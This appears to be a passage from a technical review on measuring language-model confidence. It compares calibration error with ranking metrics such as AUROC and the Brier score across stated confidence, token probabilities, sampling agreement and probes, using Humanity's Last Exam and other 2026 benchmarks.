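Resolution also includes information that the AUSE leaves out. The ideal and climatological forecasters of Gneiting and colleagues both have an AUCE of zero. Each has a constant σ (1 and 1.41) and makes normal errors, so both have an AUSE of 0.57 after division by the mean error. Yet the climatological forecaster's errors are 41% larger. The two differ in NLL by 0.35, and this difference is all resolution, which comes from better predicted means and not from a better σ. Two models can therefore tie on both a calibration error and a ranking metric while one is clearly more accurate, and only an accuracy measure or a proper score shows the difference.

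## How do ranking and calibration compare in language models?

An image classifier outputs a probability for every class, which evaluators can read directly as its confidence. A language model outputs text, so evaluators must choose how to obtain a confidence and how to decide whether an answer is right before they can compute a calibration error or a ranking metric. Both choices can change which method looks better.

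### Four ways to obtain a confidence

The simplest way to get a language model's confidence is to ask for a percentage along with its answer. How well the percentages separate right answers from wrong ones depends on when the evaluator asks. In *Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings* (2026), the percentages that Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated for mathematics questions had an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance level, when it gave them before solving the questions and 0.791 when it gave them afterward.

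The result also depends on how the evaluator asks for confidence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models with three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five phrases from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass earned 0. The rank correlations between the formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet passed in 27% of those cases. A model acting on 90% confidence would always answer, because it would expect to earn 0.7 points by answering and 0 by passing.

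The second way uses the probabilities a language model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer. Evaluators often take their geometric mean, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give a confidence of 0.6. This measures how likely the model was to use that wording, and it can be low just because the model splits its probability among several wordings of the right answer. A variant in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model state its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9 and averages over the probabilities of all ten digits. If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.7 and 5 a probability of 0.3, and these digits count as 0.95 and 0.55, the confidence is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.83.

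The third way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and measure how often the answers agree. Ghosh and colleagues drew ten answers per question, which takes about ten times as much compute. Agreement measures consistency, so a wrong answer repeated ten times gets full confidence.

The fourth way is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity whether the answer will be right. It needs access to the network, and labelled answers for training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared several signals on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The model stated the highest possible confidence 97.7% of the time, so its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554. The spread of its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.701, and probes ranged from 0.619 to 0.837, depending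 on which part of the network they read.

### What counts as a correct answer

Computing a calibration error requires marking each answer right or wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the existing metrics work directly once such a yes-or-no check exists. Multiple-choice questions provide one, but free text requires a rule for deciding whether an answer is correct. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, removed formatting differences and then accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, had another language model judge whether two answers mean the same thing. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) counts a mathematical proof as correct if a verifier accepts it.

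Grading errors can make a model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model states 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, but the grader rejects one in ten of its right answers. Its measured accuracy is then 85.5%, so it appears overconfident by 9.5 points. Its ranking also looks worse, because the rejected answers count as confident mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 automatic grades and found five errors, all correct mathematics answers rejected for their formatting.

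### The calibration error of Humanity's Last Exam

In *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published 2,500 difficult questions on more than a hundred subjects, with a calibration error next to each model's accuracy. The calculation has four steps:

1. Have the model give an explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100% for every question.
2. Have another model, o3-mini, compare each answer with the reference answer.
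3. Sort the answers by confidence and cut the list into bins with equal numbers of answers.
4. Square the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, average the squares over all answers, and take the square root.

The result is a root-mean-square error with equal-mass bins. Scale Labs' public leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* uses the code's default settings, but other benchmarks have changed the bin size, with 40 answers per bin in TCSAlgBench and 50 in *AssertBench* (2025). By chance alone, a calibrated model with 50% accuracy would have an error of about 5 percentage points with 100 answers per bin, 7 with 50 and 8 with 40.

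Scale AI, the company that built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, also published the average stated confidence of four OpenAI models.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 |

The accuracies of o3 and o4-mini differ by only 2 points, but their calibration errors differ by 23, because o3 stated much lower confidences.

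The table also contains a small inconsistency. A root-mean-square calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, but for o1 the gap is 85 points and the published error is 83. The published errors for the other three models are also 1 to 3 points smaller than their gaps. This would happen if the calculation left out a few answers but still divided by the total number. Leaving out 100 of 2,500 answers would lower an error of 85 to about 83. The discrepancy is too small to change any conclusion.

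Calibration errors on *Humanity's Last Exam* have fallen since the first results, which were all above 70. Wikipedia's article on the benchmark lists Scale's figures from May 2026: 38 for GPT-5.4 Pro, 47 for Claude Opus 4.7, 50 for Muse Spark and 51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On the leaderboard in late 2026, the most accurate model answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39. The second most accurate had an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost the same accuracy (46.4%) and an error of 51. Scale Labs gives a confidence interval for accuracy but not for calibration error, and it lists no calibration error for some entries, such as Sonnet 5.5.

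Calibration error on the exam is also higher because Phan and colleagues rejected any question that the leading models of the time could answer. Suppose one of those models was perfectly calibrated and stated 90% confidence on a set of candidate questions. The filter would remove the nine in ten that it got right, so on the exam it would state 90% and almost always be wrong. The effect should be weaker for newer models, which took no part in the filtering, but questions that misled one model may well mislead others.

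### How accuracy confounds the comparison

If a model states 90% confidence on every question, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 82 percentage points on a test where it is right 8% of the time, 44 points where it is right 46% of the time, and zero where it is right 90% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.5, the chance level, on all three tests, because a constant confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Cycles of Thought* (2024) describes the low error on easy tests as a well-known weakness of the ECE.

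*HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and reference answers in HLE and tested Gemini 3 Pro on both versions. On the revised questions, accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and calibration error fell from 74 to 45 points. Accuracy and calibration error add up to 93 or 94 in both versions, as one would expect from a model that states about 93% confidence on every question. The 29-point drop in calibration error came almost entirely from the corrected questions and answers, and the model's ability to recognise its own mistakes need not have changed.

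A falling calibration error on HLE can mean that models have become more accurate, that they state lower confidences, or both. It doesn't show whether they are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

### Stated confidence against token probability

Kim and Kang compared the two signals on the same answers, so differences in accuracy between methods couldn't affect the result. They used five open models and four question-answering datasets, which gave 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 questions each. They measured the token probabilities of each answer in different contexts, including the bare question and the prompt that had produced the answer by asking for a guess and its probability. The table shows averages over the 20 settings.

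| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.433 | 0.702 | 0.444 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 | 0.496 |
| Token probability after the full prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 | 0.392 |

After the bare question, token probability has the better ECE, but stated confidence has the better AUROC and AURC (the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better). After the full prompt, token probability is better on all three. Depending on the prompt, a researcher could therefore reach either conclusion about which one ranks better, even with the same models, questions and answers.

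The two token rows have almost the same ECE for opposite reasons. After the bare question, the average token confidence was 0.15, and it was too low in 18 of the 20 settings. After the full prompt, the average was 0.73, and it was too high in all 20. Which context gave the better ECE depended mostly on how hard the questions were. The full prompt was better calibrated in 8 of the 10 settings where accuracy was above 50%, and in none of those where it was below 50%. By contrast, the AUROC was higher with the full prompt in every setting.

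Most of these models are small, but the same shift appeared in four larger ones with up to 72 billion parameters. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also found strong AUROC but high ECE in several open models. It traced the miscalibration to probabilities that were too extreme, a fault that recalibration can often reduce.

### Stated confidence against agreement and probes

Ghosh and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Stated confidence had the better ECE, but a competing signal better separated right answers from wrong ones. They compared three signals on the 842 questions for which all three were available, and the models answered 28% of these correctly. Resolution measures how much the share of right answers varies across confidence levels.

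| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The order by ECE is the reverse of the order by resolution and by Brier score. Stated confidence has a low ECE because, after recalibration, it stayed close to the average accuracy. The recalibrated confidence never exceeded 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and question type.

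Removing the remaining miscalibration would lower the Brier score of agreement by 0.008, to about 0.138, and that of stated confidence by only 0.002. The ECE values are also close to what chance produces, since even a perfectly calibrated signal could have an ECE of up to about 0.05 on 842 questions with 15 bins. The difference in resolution is therefore the more useful result.

A weakness the table doesn't show is that Ghosh and colleagues trained the probe to predict whether the ten answers would disagree, rather than whether the answer was right. On most groups of factual questions, a simple classifier that used only the words of the question did as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe became informative. The 842 questions also come from only 10 of the 30 combinations they tested, all with models from one family.

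*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that a different method did best on each of three metrics when it tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, stated confidence had the best AURC, and a combination of signals had the best ECE. With only 50 questions, all the differences were within the noise.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of steps before they answer, so sampling repeatedly takes a lot of compute. Khanmohammadi and colleagues collected 347,496 answers from six open reasoning models on medical, legal, financial, mathematical and general questions. They trained the confidence estimators on 10,000 questions and tested them on different datasets. The table shows some of the results, averaged over datasets and models.

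| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.279 | 0.307 | 0.603 |
| Probe on individual steps | 0.197 | 0.251 | 0.598 |
| Token probabilities of the steps | 0.178 | 0.222 | 0.639 |
| Network over the sequence of steps | 0.150 | 0.216 | 0.653 |
| Classifier that reads the whole text | 0.160 | 0.217 | 0.672 |
| The same classifier with added step structure | 0.148 | 0.211 | 0.670 |

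Khanmohammadi and colleagues found no method that was best at both calibration and ranking, and concluded that there is a persistent trade-off between the two. Their averages support a weaker claim. The best method by AUROC and the best by ECE are two versions of the same classifier. Their average AUROCs differ by 0.002, while each version's AUROC varies by 0.03 to 0.04 between the six models. The two methods with the worst ECE also have the two lowest AUROCs, so calibration and ranking mostly improve together across the table.

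The tuning procedure gives better evidence that both measures matter. In early experiments, settings chosen for AUROC alone often gave very poor calibration. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore tuned every method on a weighted sum, with 60% for AUROC and 40% for 1 − ECE. Because the table reports results from this compromise, it doesn't show how well each method would rank answers if tuned for AUROC alone. Even at the best AUROC, 0.672, a wrong answer gets higher confidence than a right one in about a third of pairs.

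### Newer commercial models

Published results for the leading commercial models rarely include both ranking and calibration measures on the same questions. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured how well 33 models' stated confidence ranked their answers to up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test. Claude Opus 4.7 had an AUROC of 0.792, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.765 and GPT-5.4 0.649. On HLE, GPT-5.4 Pro had the lowest calibration error of the three developers' models. Because the tests and the versions of GPT-5.4 differ, this contrast is only a hint that, among these models too, the best calibrated may not be the best at ranking its answers.

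*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined only wrong answers. Models from six laboratories, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave 167 wrong answers when the evidence was hard to find, and stated a confidence of about 80% or more for 120 of them. A fixed confidence threshold could therefore let many wrong answers through, but these figures are not enough to determine how well the models are calibrated or how well they rank their answers. For example, if the same models stated 99% confidence for all their right answers, they would still rank their answers well.

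A model can have a better Brier score than a more accurate one. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate of 15 models, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had a better Brier score (0.103). A human tester with 70.5% accuracy scored 0.105. Someone with that accuracy who stated 70.5% confidence every time would score 0.208, so the tester must have known fairly well which of their answers were right.

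### Guessing rates measure something else

A model can also decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tests this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions (Artificial Analysis, 2025), so it measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly.

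The rates that Artificial Analysis reported in autumn 2026 differed widely. At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% (reported in November) and Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% (reported in October). Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort both had a rate of 4%. The next lowest rate was 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge.

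The rate measures willingness to abstain and does not use stated confidence. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60, at 95% confidence | 60, at 99% confidence |
| Wrong answers | 40, at 5% confidence | 4, at 99% confidence |
| Abstentions | 0 | 36 |
| Guessing rate | 100% | 10% |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.5 |

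A user can discard all of Model A's mistakes by reading its confidences, even though it always guesses. Model B rarely guesses, but its confidences don't help the user find its four remaining mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a similar point about the calibration error of HLE with two extreme cases. A model that always gives 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if it is always wrong and 100% if it is always right.

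Abstaining well depends on both calibration and ranking. The net score of AA-Omniscience adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention, so a model should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 50%. An overconfident model will answer too often, however good its ranking is. A calibrated model with poor ranking has to withhold many right answers to avoid wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. Reducing the error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers.
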